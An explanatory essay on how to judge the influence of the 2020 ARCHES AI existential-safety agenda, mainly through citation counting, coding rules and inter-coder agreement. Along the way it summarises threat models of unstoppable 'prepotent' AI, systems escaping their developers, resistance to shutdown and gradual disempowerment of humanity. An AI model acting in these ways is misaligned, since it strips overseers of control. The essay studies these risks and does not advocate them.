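# Why citation counts mislead when scoring the ARCHES research agenda

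## What ARCHES proposed and what would count as success

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* is a 2020 technical report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger about how artificial intelligence research could raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. CHAI announced the report on 30 May 2020, though the text is dated 11 June. More than half of its hundred-odd pages cover 29 numbered research topics, called directions, from transparency and explainability (Direction 1) to human-compatible equilibria (Direction 29).

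The number of papers that cite ARCHES means little as a measure of its success until we know what it was meant to achieve. It had at least two different aims, only one of which concerns its research directions.

Critch and Krueger use "existential safety" to mean preventing human extinction, which they distinguish from AI safety in general. A self-driving car that might kill a pedestrian poses a safety problem, but that problem matters for existential safety only if its solution would also work for far more powerful systems. A solution that wouldn't could make people falsely confident. They set lesser catastrophes aside because extinction is comparatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad.

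They wrote mainly for AI researchers of any seniority who already had some interest in existential safety and wanted to start thinking about its technical side. They hoped the categories and directions would also be of some use to people who knew the existing literature well. They did not try to persuade sceptics that extinction by AI is likely. They also thought ARCHES filled a gap, because they found no direct discussion of existential risk in the five earlier technical agendas they compared it with, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

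### Prepotent AI

The central concept of ARCHES is prepotent AI, which Critch and Krueger define by two conditions. First, deploying the technology would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that they should. Changing its course somewhat does not count as stopping it.

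Prepotent AI has to meet both clauses. The first clause alone corresponds roughly to "transformative AI", a term from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation, so prepotent AI is the part of transformative AI that people cannot stop. An AI technology that remade farming and manufacturing everywhere, but that governments could still switch off, would be transformative but not prepotent.

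Prepotence also differs from superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger chose not to start from superintelligence because an AI system could be dangerous without it, just as a virus can kill a large animal by getting past its immune system, without being cleverer than the animal. They list several capabilities, any one of which might be enough for prepotence: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself faster than civilisation can respond, or manipulating nations into ceding control of their resources.

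A group of machines with no common plan can also be prepotent. ARCHES defines an "AI system" as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate. It describes an economy of autonomous corporations that mine, manufacture and trade with one another until they no longer need human customers or workers. That economy could be prepotent even though nobody designed it as a whole and no single part of it need be superintelligent.

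Prepotence is therefore a logically weaker property than superintelligence, since a system has to meet fewer conditions. CHAI also concluded that prepotence is likely to arrive earlier. Critch's short definition is looser than the one in the report, and covers AI that is either very difficult or impossible for coordinated humans to turn off. Anyone looking for the concept in later papers must decide whether the looser version counts.

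A prepotent system is not necessarily fatal to humanity. Critch and Krueger call it misaligned when humanity could not survive its deployment. They argue that this would be likely if nobody took great care, because people can live only within a narrow range of temperature, air and food supply, and most large changes to the planet would push conditions outside that range. They then classify the ways such a system might be deployed. There may be no single team responsible for it, its developers may not recognize that it is prepotent or misaligned, it may get out against their wishes, or they may release it deliberately. ARCHES also describes four social conditions that raise the risk, including development races and the economic displacement of humans. A later author could use any of these ideas without working on any of the research directions.

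### The delegation taxonomy

ARCHES arranges its research directions in a grid. Critch and Krueger treat the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which one or more people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They prefer this word to "alignment", the usual name for making an AI system behave in accordance with someone's values, because it is fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person but much less clear what it means for several systems to be aligned with several people.

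The taxonomy has four types, named by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. A "single" human can also be an institution, if it is unified enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Within each type, ARCHES considers three human abilities. Comprehension means understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction means telling it what to do. Control means keeping or regaining command of the situation when the first two have failed, for instance by shutting the system down. The 29 research directions are spread unevenly across these combinations of type and ability.

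| Delegation type | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

One direction from each type gives a sense of the range.

- **Single/single:** Direction 10, corrigibility, asks for systems that cooperate when their makers try to correct them or shut them down.
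- **Single/multi:** Direction 14, interpretable machine language, asks that people be able to understand the messages AI systems send one another. One suggestion is to have a human read a few of the messages during training and penalise the system heavily for any that make no sense.
- **Multi/single:** Direction 22, modeling human committee deliberation, is about a system that serves a committee and has to anticipate what the members would decide after talking it through.
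- **Multi/multi:** Direction 26, capacity oversight criteria, asks how much computing power, data or other capacity a group would need in order to build prepotent AI, so that outsiders know when to insist on an audit.

Most directions come with an everyday analogy, a scenario in which the work would help, and pointers to existing research. Nearly all include a warning about side effects. The warning for Direction 26 is that developers might cluster just below any published limit, as drivers do with speed limits. Some directions conflict with each other. Direction 21 asks that a committee be able to discuss an AI system without the system acting on what was said, and ARCHES acknowledges that this runs contrary to Direction 22. Adding up progress across the list would count progress on both.

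ARCHES also uses the grid to argue that single/single success would turn into a multi/multi situation quite quickly. Once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it, and its makers or their competitors will want to copy it. Critch and Krueger conclude that it is wise to study the multi/multi case before the world needs the answers. A reader might accept that conclusion and change how they think about AI risk without being interested in any particular research direction.

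### What the authors said they wanted

Critch stated his two aims most plainly on his web page for ARCHES. He wanted to represent the diverse and complicated ways in which a wide variety of AI research relates to existential safety, and to introduce the concept of prepotence. He also hoped, more generally, that the report would help people in AI safety and AI ethics treat existential safety as a less ambiguous subject.

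In the joint preface, Critch and Krueger state a more modest primary goal, which is to illustrate how researchers who already care about existential safety might begin to think about it from several technical perspectives. They decline to rank the research directions. In section 1.3 they say that they chose directions with some potential to improve existential safety and deliberately sampled from different parts of the field. They did not exclude topics with other uses, and they expected people to pursue many of the directions for reasons entirely unrelated to existential safety.

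That expectation matters a good deal for scoring, because if preference learning (Direction 6) flourished after 2020, the authors had predicted roughly that, whether or not anyone read ARCHES. ARCHES could still influence which way the work went. Under Direction 6 it asks for methods that would still work on much more advanced systems. Under Direction 13, rigorous coordination models, it favours schemes in which a human can be one of the coordinating parties. Critch's later post rating research areas, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, makes a related distinction between an area, which is a topic that groups of people already work on, and a direction, which is the way he would like the area to move. By that standard, "preference learning" is the name of an area, and the text under the heading gives the direction. Success would mean that work in the area moved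 in that direction, which is harder to see than growth in the amount of work.

ARCHES does not rank its research directions, and its two authors disagreed about priorities outside the report, so a scorer who weights the directions by importance has to take a side between them. Critch discussed ARCHES on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, and the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, summarised his reasoning. He argued that companies have strong incentives to solve single/single problems themselves, but that when many people and many systems produce a bad outcome together, there is often no one to blame, so preventing it becomes nobody's job. He would therefore advise a researcher with no preference of their own to choose delegation involving several stakeholders over transparency, though he thought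 it mattered far more that people choose work they find intellectually enriching. In the comments on the newsletter, someone writing as an author of ARCHES, who must be Krueger, replied that economic incentives would not get the single/single problem solved well enough or soon enough.

A score based only on directions has a larger defect: it leaves out Critch's second goal. Suppose no project began or changed because of a direction in ARCHES, but researchers and regulators had got into the habit of asking whether a new system would be unstoppable once deployed. The score would be zero, even though the second goal would have been met about as fully as Critch could have wished. Such a score measures even the first goal badly. Someone who reads the warnings under Direction 7, human belief inference, and drops a project that could help machines deceive people has understood how that research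 relates to existential safety, but has produced no paper to count.

Early readers may not have read ARCHES for its research directions. The Alignment Newsletter's first summary of ARCHES left them out. The summary's writer explained in a forum thread, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, that including them would have made the summary too long, and that the introduction and categorisation seemed more important on average. People who knew ARCHES only from that summary could have learned its categories without learning what Direction 14 was.

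### Framing influence, direction-level uptake and independent convergence

An assessment of ARCHES has to distinguish at least two kinds of effect from each other and from work that only appears to be an effect.

**Framing influence** is the effect of ARCHES on the concepts, categories or risks that later authors use. For example, a legal scholar might read ARCHES and then, in a paper on liability, sort accidents into single/single and multi/multi cases.

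**Direction-level uptake** means that researchers started or changed work on a specific direction because of ARCHES. For example, a doctoral student working on a project about cooperating robots might read Direction 14 and add a penalty for messages that people cannot follow.

**Independent convergence** is work that matches a direction but would have happened without ARCHES. For example, even if its engineers had never heard of the report, a warehouse company might make its robots' messages readable because debugging them had become too expensive.

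Framing influence has at least one real example. In October 2020, a blog essay titled *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* took up three of Critch's distinctions: existential safety versus safety, delegation versus alignment, and prepotent AI versus superintelligent AI. The writer had been listening to the podcast. All three distinctions come from the framing of ARCHES rather than its research directions.

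The student's project and the warehouse company's could produce very similar papers. The projects differ in what would have happened if Critch and Krueger had never written the report, and the finished papers may not show this.

Some real effects also fall between the definitions. ARCHES leaves the single/multi control cell of its grid empty. It describes problems that belong there, such as a group of systems that becomes dangerous when most but not all of its members shut down, and leaves readers to find a way to work on them. A researcher who did so would have started a project because of ARCHES, but the project would belong to none of the 29 directions. Under the definitions here, it counts as framing influence because the researcher took a category and a risk from ARCHES.

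A single later paper can also show more than one of the three. Suppose a paper on communication between AI agents reports two experiments. The team planned the first before ARCHES appeared and would have run it regardless, so it is independent convergence. They added the second after reading Direction 14, so it is direction-level uptake. In the introduction they call their setting "single/multi delegation", a phrase they got from ARCHES, which is framing influence. Giving the whole paper one label would leave out the other two, so it makes more sense to label its parts separately. The totals for the three labels can then add up to more than the number of papers.

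## What the citation total counts and what it leaves out

The number of papers found to cite ARCHES depends a good deal on where people look. An aggregator page stored in April 2026 showed 44 citations, but that figure needs to be verified. To be worth quoting, a total needs the name of the index, the date of the search and the list of citing works, so that other people can check it.

### Building the list

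A scorer should search several indexes and copy out the citing works from each, rather than record only the totals. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of 120,323 transportation papers, used OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works, and Crossref, a registry where publishers deposit details of their publications. The two often gave different counts for the same paper, and the study took the larger count as a minimum. For a single report, a scorer can easily get a more complete count by merging the lists and removing duplicates. If one index has 30 citing papers, another has 20, and 12 appear in both, the larger count is 30 but the merged list has 38.

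Google Scholar offers no way to export results, so Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2020) had to write their own program to collect them for *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*, and solved the site's CAPTCHAs by hand. They wanted millions of citations, but ARCHES has few enough to copy and paste.

The next step is to merge versions. ARCHES is on the preprint server arXiv and Critch's website, and is cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum. The ready-made reference on Critch and Krueger's web page gives Critch's site as the place of publication, so an author who copied it cited a different version from one who used arXiv's reference. An index may keep a separate record for each version and divide the citations between them. Versions of the citing works also need merging, since a preprint and the journal article it became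 are one work.

Software can do some of this matching. Martín-Martín and colleagues first matched documents by DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles carry. They then compared the remaining titles by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. They accepted a match if the similarity was at least 0.8 and the title had at least 30 characters, or if the similarity was at least 0.7 and the first author was the same.

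Similarity can be measured as one minus the number of character changes divided by the length of the longer title. The full title of ARCHES has 55 characters, and adding the acronym in brackets takes nine more, which gives a similarity of 0.86 and a correct match. But a forum post called *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* adds only eleven characters and scores 0.83. The rule would merge it with ARCHES, although someone else wrote it, so a person has to check the matches.

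Someone should also open each citing work to check that it contains the reference. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, describe an investigation of three journals from one publisher, in which at least 9% of the references examined in the Crossref records were missing from the articles.

Self-citations, meaning any work with Critch or Krueger among its authors, should stay on the list but be marked. They are poor evidence that ARCHES persuaded anyone else, but they may show what its authors did next. Reading the names on each paper is a safer way to identify self-citations than relying on an index's author profiles. Borrego and Urbano found the economist Claudia Goldin's publications scattered over three OpenAlex profiles. An index can also combine different people's work in one profile. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, found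 one profile, under the name Xiaohong Chen, with 19,030 publications.

Author pages don't reliably give the total either. In June 2026, the Rankless page *Andrew Critch*, which uses OpenAlex data, listed 63 citations for 11 works. ARCHES is not among the titles shown, but six of the eleven entries have no title. The most cited of those six has 28 citations, the same number Rankless attributes to management science and operations research, so it is probably a paper on decision-making rather than ARCHES.

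The citation total depends on the search date because indexes add recent citations late. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether language models share researchers' taste in ideas, assembled a large collection of papers and found that every index it used lagged on recent preprints. A total collected today will therefore miss some citations from the past few months.

Yearly figures need even more care. *Assessing the Reliability of Longitudinal Bibliometric Rankings under Incomplete Citation Histories* (2026) warns that a publication can have a cumulative total while its stored annual history is missing one or more years. A reader who treats the gap as zero might conclude that interest in ARCHES had collapsed. Counting citations by the dates of the citing works avoids this error.

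### Why the indexes disagree

Martín-Martín and colleagues provide the best measurement of the differences. In May and June 2019 they searched six indexes for every citation they could get to 2,515 highly cited English-language documents from 2006, spread over 252 subjects. They pooled the results into about three million citations and calculated the share found in each index. Three of their eight subject areas are relevant to ARCHES, which has potential readers in computer science, policy and philosophy.

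| Index | Engineering and computer science | Social sciences | Humanities, literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Microsoft Academic | 63% | 47% | 39% |
| Scopus | 61% | 40% | 31% |
| Dimensions | 54% | 36% | 29% |
| Web of Science | 48% | 33% | 25% |
| COCI | 30% | 20% | 18% |

Much of this comes from what each index tries to cover. Google Scholar includes anything on the web that looks academic, including theses and reports. Scopus and Web of Science are subscription databases that select the publications they cover. COCI contains only the reference lists that publishers have made openly available through Crossref. Across all subjects, 26% of the citations were in Google Scholar alone, and only 21% were in all six indexes.

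The figures are old and describe famous publications. The selective databases probably miss a larger share of citations to a report like ARCHES, which never appeared in a journal and whose readers often publish preprints. Given the drop from the first column to the last, a philosophy paper that borrows the idea of prepotence is also more likely to be missing outside Google Scholar than a machine-learning paper that mentions a research direction. The indexes may therefore miss the influence of the report's framing more easily than the uptake of its research directions.

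Microsoft has since closed Microsoft Academic, but its data are still used in OpenAlex, which opened in 2022, and in Semantic Scholar, another free search engine. OpenAlex drops any reference to a work it has not indexed, and Borrego and Urbano found that it sometimes loses references to works it has indexed. One article they checked listed nine references, of which OpenAlex had five. They also report a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications, for which OpenAlex held 586 million references, Web of Science 725 million and Scopus 727 million. If OpenAlex loses a paper's reference to ARCHES, its citation total for ARCHES will not include that paper.

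Split versions can distort a paper's citation count far more. Li and colleagues report that "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer architecture behind today's language models, had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar, about 32 times its 6,466 in OpenAlex. They explain that Google Scholar tends to combine the versions of a paper, while OpenAlex keeps preprint, conference and journal versions apart and counts mainly citations from formally published work. Borrego and Urbano found a *Nature* article with 66,550 citations on one OpenAlex record and 3,729 on another.

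Li and colleagues argue that such errors hardly affect their conclusions, because they compare whole subfields and count every paper the same way. That's reasonable for a study of more than 100,000 papers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to count the citations to one report with at least three addresses.

### Reception outside the indexes

An index records a citation only when it finds a reference list that software can read in a document it classifies as scholarly. Podcasts meet neither condition, and forum posts usually have links instead of references. A course reading list may assign ARCHES to every student without producing a citation.

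*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, an October 2020 essay, quotes ARCHES at length and has footnotes like an academic paper. It also records how ARCHES changed the writer's mind, which few journal articles do. The writer had assumed, without examining the idea, that solving the alignment problem would prevent an AI catastrophe, until reading Critch's argument that systems could each be aligned and still destroy humanity through their combined effects. But the essay is on a personal website, so a citation total taken from scholarly indexes would normally leave it out.

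The essay provides almost no evidence about the research directions, because its writer calls that part of ARCHES "extremely interesting and worth reading" and then leaves it aside as beyond the essay's scope. Other informal responses also focus mostly on other parts of ARCHES. The second half of the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode on ARCHES has chapters on prepotent AI, human frailty, delegation and the multiplicity thesis, and the closest it comes to a research topic is a chapter on multi-stakeholder objectives. In the forum thread *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, one reader found the section on "AI pollution", which is about how people might lose control of AI development, especially interesting.

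Adding these sources to the total would strengthen the case that ARCHES influenced how people frame the subject, but would add little evidence that they took up its specific research directions. The sources are only a few public discussions, though, and could miss people such as a student who chose a thesis topic after reading a forum summary and left no public trace of it.

### Why authors cite

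Even a complete list of citations would not show why each author cited ARCHES. Sociologists have traditionally explained citation in two ways. In Robert Merton's normative theory, scientists cite mainly to give credit for ideas they have used. Social constructivists argue that scientists also cite to persuade readers and defend their claims, whether or not the earlier work influenced them.

Two reviews concluded that authors cite papers for both scientific and non-scientific reasons. *What do citation counts measure?* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2008) covered about 30 studies from the early 1960s to mid-2005. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) updated that review with 41 studies published between 2006 and 2018.

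The evidence doesn't support the cynical view very well. In one of the later studies, 32 French chemists reviewed 1,410 of their references and found only 20 that were purely social. Most citations seem to be sincere but don't rely heavily on the cited work. Another study asked 99 psychologists and biologists why they had cited particular works. The most common reason was general background (37.3%), followed by conceptual ideas (31.0%). Methods and data accounted for 13.4%.

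Researchers have also tried to separate the citations that matter from the rest. Tahamtan and Bornmann describe two such attempts from 2015, both using papers in computational linguistics. Valenzuela and colleagues labelled a citation important if the later paper had used or extended the earlier one, which was true of 14.6% of the 465 citing and cited pairs they sampled. Zhu and colleagues went through about 3,100 references in 100 papers and classed 10.3% as influential.

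If those shares held for a report with 44 citations, about five or six of the citing papers would draw on it substantially. There is no strong reason to think they do, because ARCHES is an agenda, not a software tool or a dataset, and people may use agendas differently. Bornmann and Daniel also thought the studies they reviewed were scarcely reliable, because the designs varied so much and other researchers could hardly replicate the results. A paper that built on the definition of prepotent AI would also count among the five or six, even if it pursued none of the research directions.

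### What counts are good for

Citation counts cost almost nothing, and anyone with the list and the rules can reproduce them, which isn't true of a panel's opinion. Over large sets of papers, they also tend to agree with expert judgement. Despite their doubts, Bornmann and Daniel reported evidence that people's motives for citing are not so varied or random that citation stops being a reliable measure of impact.

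Citation counts work in large sets because errors average out. If each paper's count reflects its value to other researchers plus an independent error, such as the effect of a catchy title or a well-connected author, the error in an average over *n* papers shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. For a department with 400 papers, it is a twentieth of the error for one paper. ARCHES is a single paper, so averaging does not reduce the error in its count.

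ARCHES also contains 29 separate research directions, but a citation is to the whole document, so the total doesn't show whether a paper cited it for Direction 14 or Direction 26. Sorting the citations by direction wouldn't help much. Even if all 44 were about directions, each direction would average 1.5, and the difference between one citation and two could easily be chance.

### Equal totals, different uptake

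We can write the total as a sum over what the citations are for:

*C* = *G* + *F* + *O* + *M* + *U*

The total number of citing works is *C* = *G* + *F* + *O* + *M* + *U*. *G* is the number that cite ARCHES as a general reference on AI risk, *F* the number that use its concepts or taxonomy, and *O* the number that criticise it or cite it for some other reason. *M* counts passing mentions of a research direction, as in a survey of related work. *U* counts uptake of individual directions, and is the sum of 29 terms, *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*₂₉. A paper that cites ARCHES for two purposes can count as half in each, so the parts still add up to the total. Finding out which purposes occur in practice requires coding the actual citations.

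Two agendas can have the same *C* and very different values of *U*. Take two invented ones with 40 citations each.

| Purpose of the citation | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| General reference on AI risk (*G*) | 20 | 5 |
| Concepts or taxonomy (*F*) | 15 | 4 |
| Criticism and other uses (*O*) | 3 | 1 |
| Passing mention of a direction (*M*) | 2 | 6 |
| Work begun or changed because of a direction (*U*) | 0 | 24 |
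| **Total (*C*)** | **40** | **40** |

Nobody took up a direction from Agenda A, while Agenda B led to 24 pieces of work. Agenda A isn't necessarily a failure, since 15 papers use its concepts, and that may have been its main purpose. Agenda B may be less successful than it looks, because all 24 pieces of work could belong to one direction, in which case the other 28 directions had no visible effect.

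### Two kinds of error

The citation total covers only works that cite ARCHES, but people can take up one of its research directions without citing it. To include their work, an evaluator would have to check, for each later paper on a direction's topic, whether its authors took up the direction because of ARCHES and whether they cited the report.

| | ARCHES cited | ARCHES not cited |
|---|---|---|
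| **Direction taken up because of ARCHES** | Correctly counted | Missed uptake (false negative) |
| **Direction not taken up because of ARCHES** | False credit (false positive) | Correctly left out |

The citation total gives ARCHES false credit when a team plans its project without help from ARCHES and then cites it in the introduction, perhaps because a reviewer suggested it. The team converged on the work independently, but the citation makes it look like uptake. The total misses uptake when a researcher gets an idea from ARCHES but cites something else, such as a later paper by the same authors, or absorbs the idea and forgets where it came from.

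The citation total counts papers that took up an ARCHES direction and cited ARCHES, but it also counts papers that cited it without taking up a direction (false credit). It leaves out papers that took up a direction without citing ARCHES (missed uptake). The total therefore overstates true uptake by the false credit minus the missed uptake. Suppose that 3 of 40 citations reflect real uptake, the other 37 are false credit, and 9 more papers took up a direction without citing ARCHES. True uptake is 12, and the total overstates it by 28. If there were 37 papers with missed uptake instead of 9, true uptake would be 40 and the total would be exactly right, even though 37 of the 40 citations would still be false credit.

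A scorer can remove much of the false credit by reading the passages that cite ARCHES. Missed uptake is harder to correct because papers that take up the agenda without citing it are not on the list of citing papers. The scorer has to find them by searching by researcher or topic.

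## How to code the citations, and what citing papers use ARCHES for

To remove false credit, a scorer has to read every passage that cites ARCHES and record what the citation is for, a method called citation-context coding. Two people will often read the same passage differently, so scorers need written rules before they start.

### The codebook

Coders should code each passage separately. A passage is the sentence that contains the citation, plus the sentences on either side if its meaning depends on them. When the citation is in a footnote, the coder also reads the sentence in the main text that the footnote belongs to. A paper that cites ARCHES in three places has three passages, and it gets every code assigned to any of them.

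| Code | Give this code when | Withhold it when |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepotence** | The author uses the term "prepotent AI", or its definition, and credits ARCHES | The author writes only of transformative AI or superintelligence |
| **Delegation taxonomy** | The author sorts problems by the number of humans and AI systems, using at least one of the four types | The author merely prefers the word "delegation" to "alignment" |
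| **Other framing** | The author takes another concept, distinction or risk from ARCHES | Almost any work on AI risk would have supported the point equally well |
| **Item in a list of agendas** | The author names ARCHES among other research agendas or taxonomies | The author uses something more specific from ARCHES in the same passage |
| **General mention of existential risk** | The author cites ARCHES to show that AI may be dangerous, or that people study the danger | The author uses something more specific from ARCHES in the same passage |
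| **Specific direction** | The author names one of the 29 directions, gives its argument, or cites particular pages for its topic | The author says only that ARCHES contains research directions |
| **Criticism** | The author disputes a claim made in ARCHES or points out a fault in it | The author disputes something that Critch or Krueger said elsewhere |

Authors often cite several works in one pair of brackets. The code for such a citation should depend on the claim it supports, so not every group citation is a general mention. If an author writes that AI systems might invent a language no person can read, and cites ARCHES along with four other works, the passage gets the code for a specific direction, because that is the argument of Direction 14.

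A coder will recognise that argument only if they know the directions, so each coder should have a sheet listing the 29 titles with a one-sentence description of the research each direction proposes. Without it, they would find the directions that authors cite by name but miss the others, which would make directions look rarer than they are.

Some passages will use Critch's looser version of prepotence, which includes AI that is merely very difficult to turn off. These should get the prepotence code and a note that the use is loose, so that anyone who wants the strict definition can leave them out.

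The codes map onto the terms of the sum in the previous section, *C* = *G* + *F* + *O* + *M* + *U*. General mentions count toward *G*. Citations for prepotence, the taxonomy or other framing count toward *F*, and criticism and lists of agendas count toward *O*. Citations for a specific direction count toward *M* if they are passing mentions and *U* if they show uptake, and coders need a further test to distinguish the two.

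### When a direction counts as taken up

A paper should count towards direction-level uptake only if it meets two requirements. It must name the direction or give the direction's argument in a passage that cites ARCHES. It must also contribute work on that direction, such as an experiment, a proof, a method or a dataset. A survey that describes the direction doesn't qualify, and neither does a call for others to work on it.

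Suppose a team publishes a new method for making AI systems accept shutdown, and cites ARCHES only in the opening sentence, as evidence that people worry about extinction. The paper is on the same topic as Direction 10, but nothing connects the citation to that direction, so the first requirement keeps the paper out of *U*. The second requirement keeps out a literature review with one sentence on each of the 29 directions, which would otherwise add 29 cases of uptake despite containing none of the research.

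The work must also pursue the aim of the research direction. Under Direction 6, for example, a paper on learning customers' preferences in order to recommend films would qualify only if it addressed whether the method would still work on much more advanced systems.

This test will miss some real uptake, since the team with the shutdown method may have got the idea from Direction 10 without saying so. Coders should keep a separate list of relevant papers that cite ARCHES only in general terms, since their authors are good people to ask whether ARCHES influenced the work. A paper that passes the test is only a candidate for uptake, because a team may describe Direction 10 accurately but have planned the whole project before reading it.

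### Checking that two coders agree

Two people should code all the passages without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree, the rules are unclear or the passages are ambiguous, and the totals will depend on who did the coding.

The simplest measure is the share of passages on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. If both coders rarely use a code, they will agree on most passages merely by withholding it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

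κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share we would expect if each coder assigned the code at random, at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Because a passage can have several codes, each code needs its own kappa.

Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, read 40 passages and decide whether each one cites a specific direction.

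| | Ben: direction | Ben: no direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: direction** | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **Ana: no direction** | 1 | 31 | 32 |
| **Total** | 6 | 34 | 40 |

Ana and Ben agree on 36 of the 40 passages, so *p*ₒ = 0.90. Ana gives the code to 20% of the passages and Ben to 15%. By chance, they would both give it 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time and both withhold it 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time, so *p*ₑ = 0.71. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.66. That is decent agreement, though less impressive than the raw 90%.

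The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be much wider for a rarer code. Suppose Ana and Ben each find two passages that cite a direction, but not the same two. They agree on 36 of 40 passages, so *p*ₒ is still 0.90, but *p*ₑ is 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05. They never agree that a passage cites a direction, which is the only thing a scorer wanted to know.

Kappa is also imprecise when there are few passages. In the first example, its standard error is roughly √(0.90 × 0.10 / 40) / 0.29, or 0.16, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.98. A scorer should publish the four numbers in the table along with kappa, so readers can see how much kappa depends on a few passages.

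Ana and Ben should then discuss the four passages they coded differently, improve the rules and recode everything. They should report the kappa from before the discussion, since people who have just talked through their differences will naturally agree.

### Using a language model as a coder

After two people have coded the passages that cite ARCHES, a language model could check their coding. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used a model this way in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They read the titles and abstracts of 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and sorted them into categories of safety research. They then had a language model check their choices, and changed some of them as a result.

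Their study also shows the risk of using software to collect papers. A fault in their code excluded some relevant papers from the first version, and they had to issue a corrected one. Someone using a program to find passages that cite ARCHES should open a sample of the papers in which it found none.

A scorer should test a model on ARCHES passages that people have already coded before using it to code more. Accuracy on another collection of citations is a poor guide because the codes and passages would be different. Accuracy on the ARCHES passages can also mislead. If 4 of 44 passages cite a specific direction, a model that always answers "no direction" is right 40 times, or 91% of the time, but misses all 4 passages that cite one.

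A second model might find three of the four and wrongly flag five others. Its accuracy is only 38 out of 44, or 86%, but it is far more useful, because a person can reject five false alarms in a few minutes. The figures to ask for are recall, the share of real cases that the model finds (three out of four here), and precision, the share of flagged cases that are real (three out of eight).

Models would save little time in coding a few dozen citing papers. They would save more in the search for missed uptake, where a scorer may have to screen thousands of papers on a topic, none of which cite ARCHES.

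### What four citing papers take from ARCHES

Four works published between 2021 and 2025 show how the codebook performs on real passages.

The easiest citation to code is in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024), which argues that current methods for testing AI systems are dangerously flawed. Its first sentence cites ARCHES and five other works to support the statement that interest in reducing AI risks has exploded. This is a general mention of existential risk. The paper later lists particular hazards and cites a separate source for each, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for negative side effects. *Concrete Problems* is also among the six works cited in the first sentence, but ARCHES is not cited for any of the particular hazards.

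Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes more use of ARCHES. This report for Open Philanthropy examines whether power-seeking AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. In a footnote, Carlsmith uses the ARCHES taxonomy to explain that the report covers single-single and multi-single delegation, which he describes as aligning AI behaviour with the intentions of a designer or a set of designers. The taxonomy code clearly applies. The influence seems slight, though, because Carlsmith could have stated the same limits without the labels and without changing the argument.

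The rest of the footnote is harder to code. Carlsmith says that Critch wants multi-multi delegation to be the focus. Carlsmith disagrees, because he would feel substantially better about the situation if single-single alignment were solved. Under the rule, this passage doesn't get the criticism code, because Carlsmith links to a separate text by Critch for the view he rejects, and ARCHES doesn't rank its directions.

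A second coder could reasonably object that ARCHES says it is wise to study the multi/multi case before the world needs the answers, and that someone who thinks single/single work matters most might be disputing this. But one can accept the advice to start early and still reject the view that multi/multi should be the main focus. The codebook should include this footnote as an example, because cases like it will probably cause much of the disagreement between coders.

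Carlsmith also had a good opportunity to use prepotence, having to choose a threshold for systems capable enough to be dangerous. In explaining the choice, Carlsmith discusses human-level AI, superintelligence, artificial general intelligence and transformative AI, but not prepotent AI. The footnote on delegation shows that Carlsmith knew of ARCHES, so the omission is weak evidence that the concept didn't seem necessary even to a reader working on a very similar subject.

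Delaney and colleagues cite ARCHES twice, for different purposes. They built their categories from a review of existing agendas and taxonomies and from conversations with experts, and they list ARCHES in a footnote among the seven main sources they consulted. This citation counts as an item in a list of agendas. ARCHES may also have been a framing influence, since they were looking for categories and it contains some, but they don't say in the footnote what they took from each source.

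Delaney and colleagues cite ARCHES a second time in a section on "safety by design", which describes attempts to build AI systems with formal proofs that the risk is below some threshold. They cite pages 43–44, alongside one other source, for this particular technical topic, so the passage gets the code for a specific direction. It doesn't count as uptake, because they are surveying research on formal proofs and contribute none themselves. A coder who had stopped at the list of seven sources would have missed this passage.

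*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without a sudden takeover. People influence economies, cultures and states partly because those systems need human labour and thought. If AI gradually replaces both, the systems may stop serving human interests without any AI system plotting against people. The paper's review of related work cites ARCHES for its warning that research on the global impact of AI should consider the side effects of many systems interacting.

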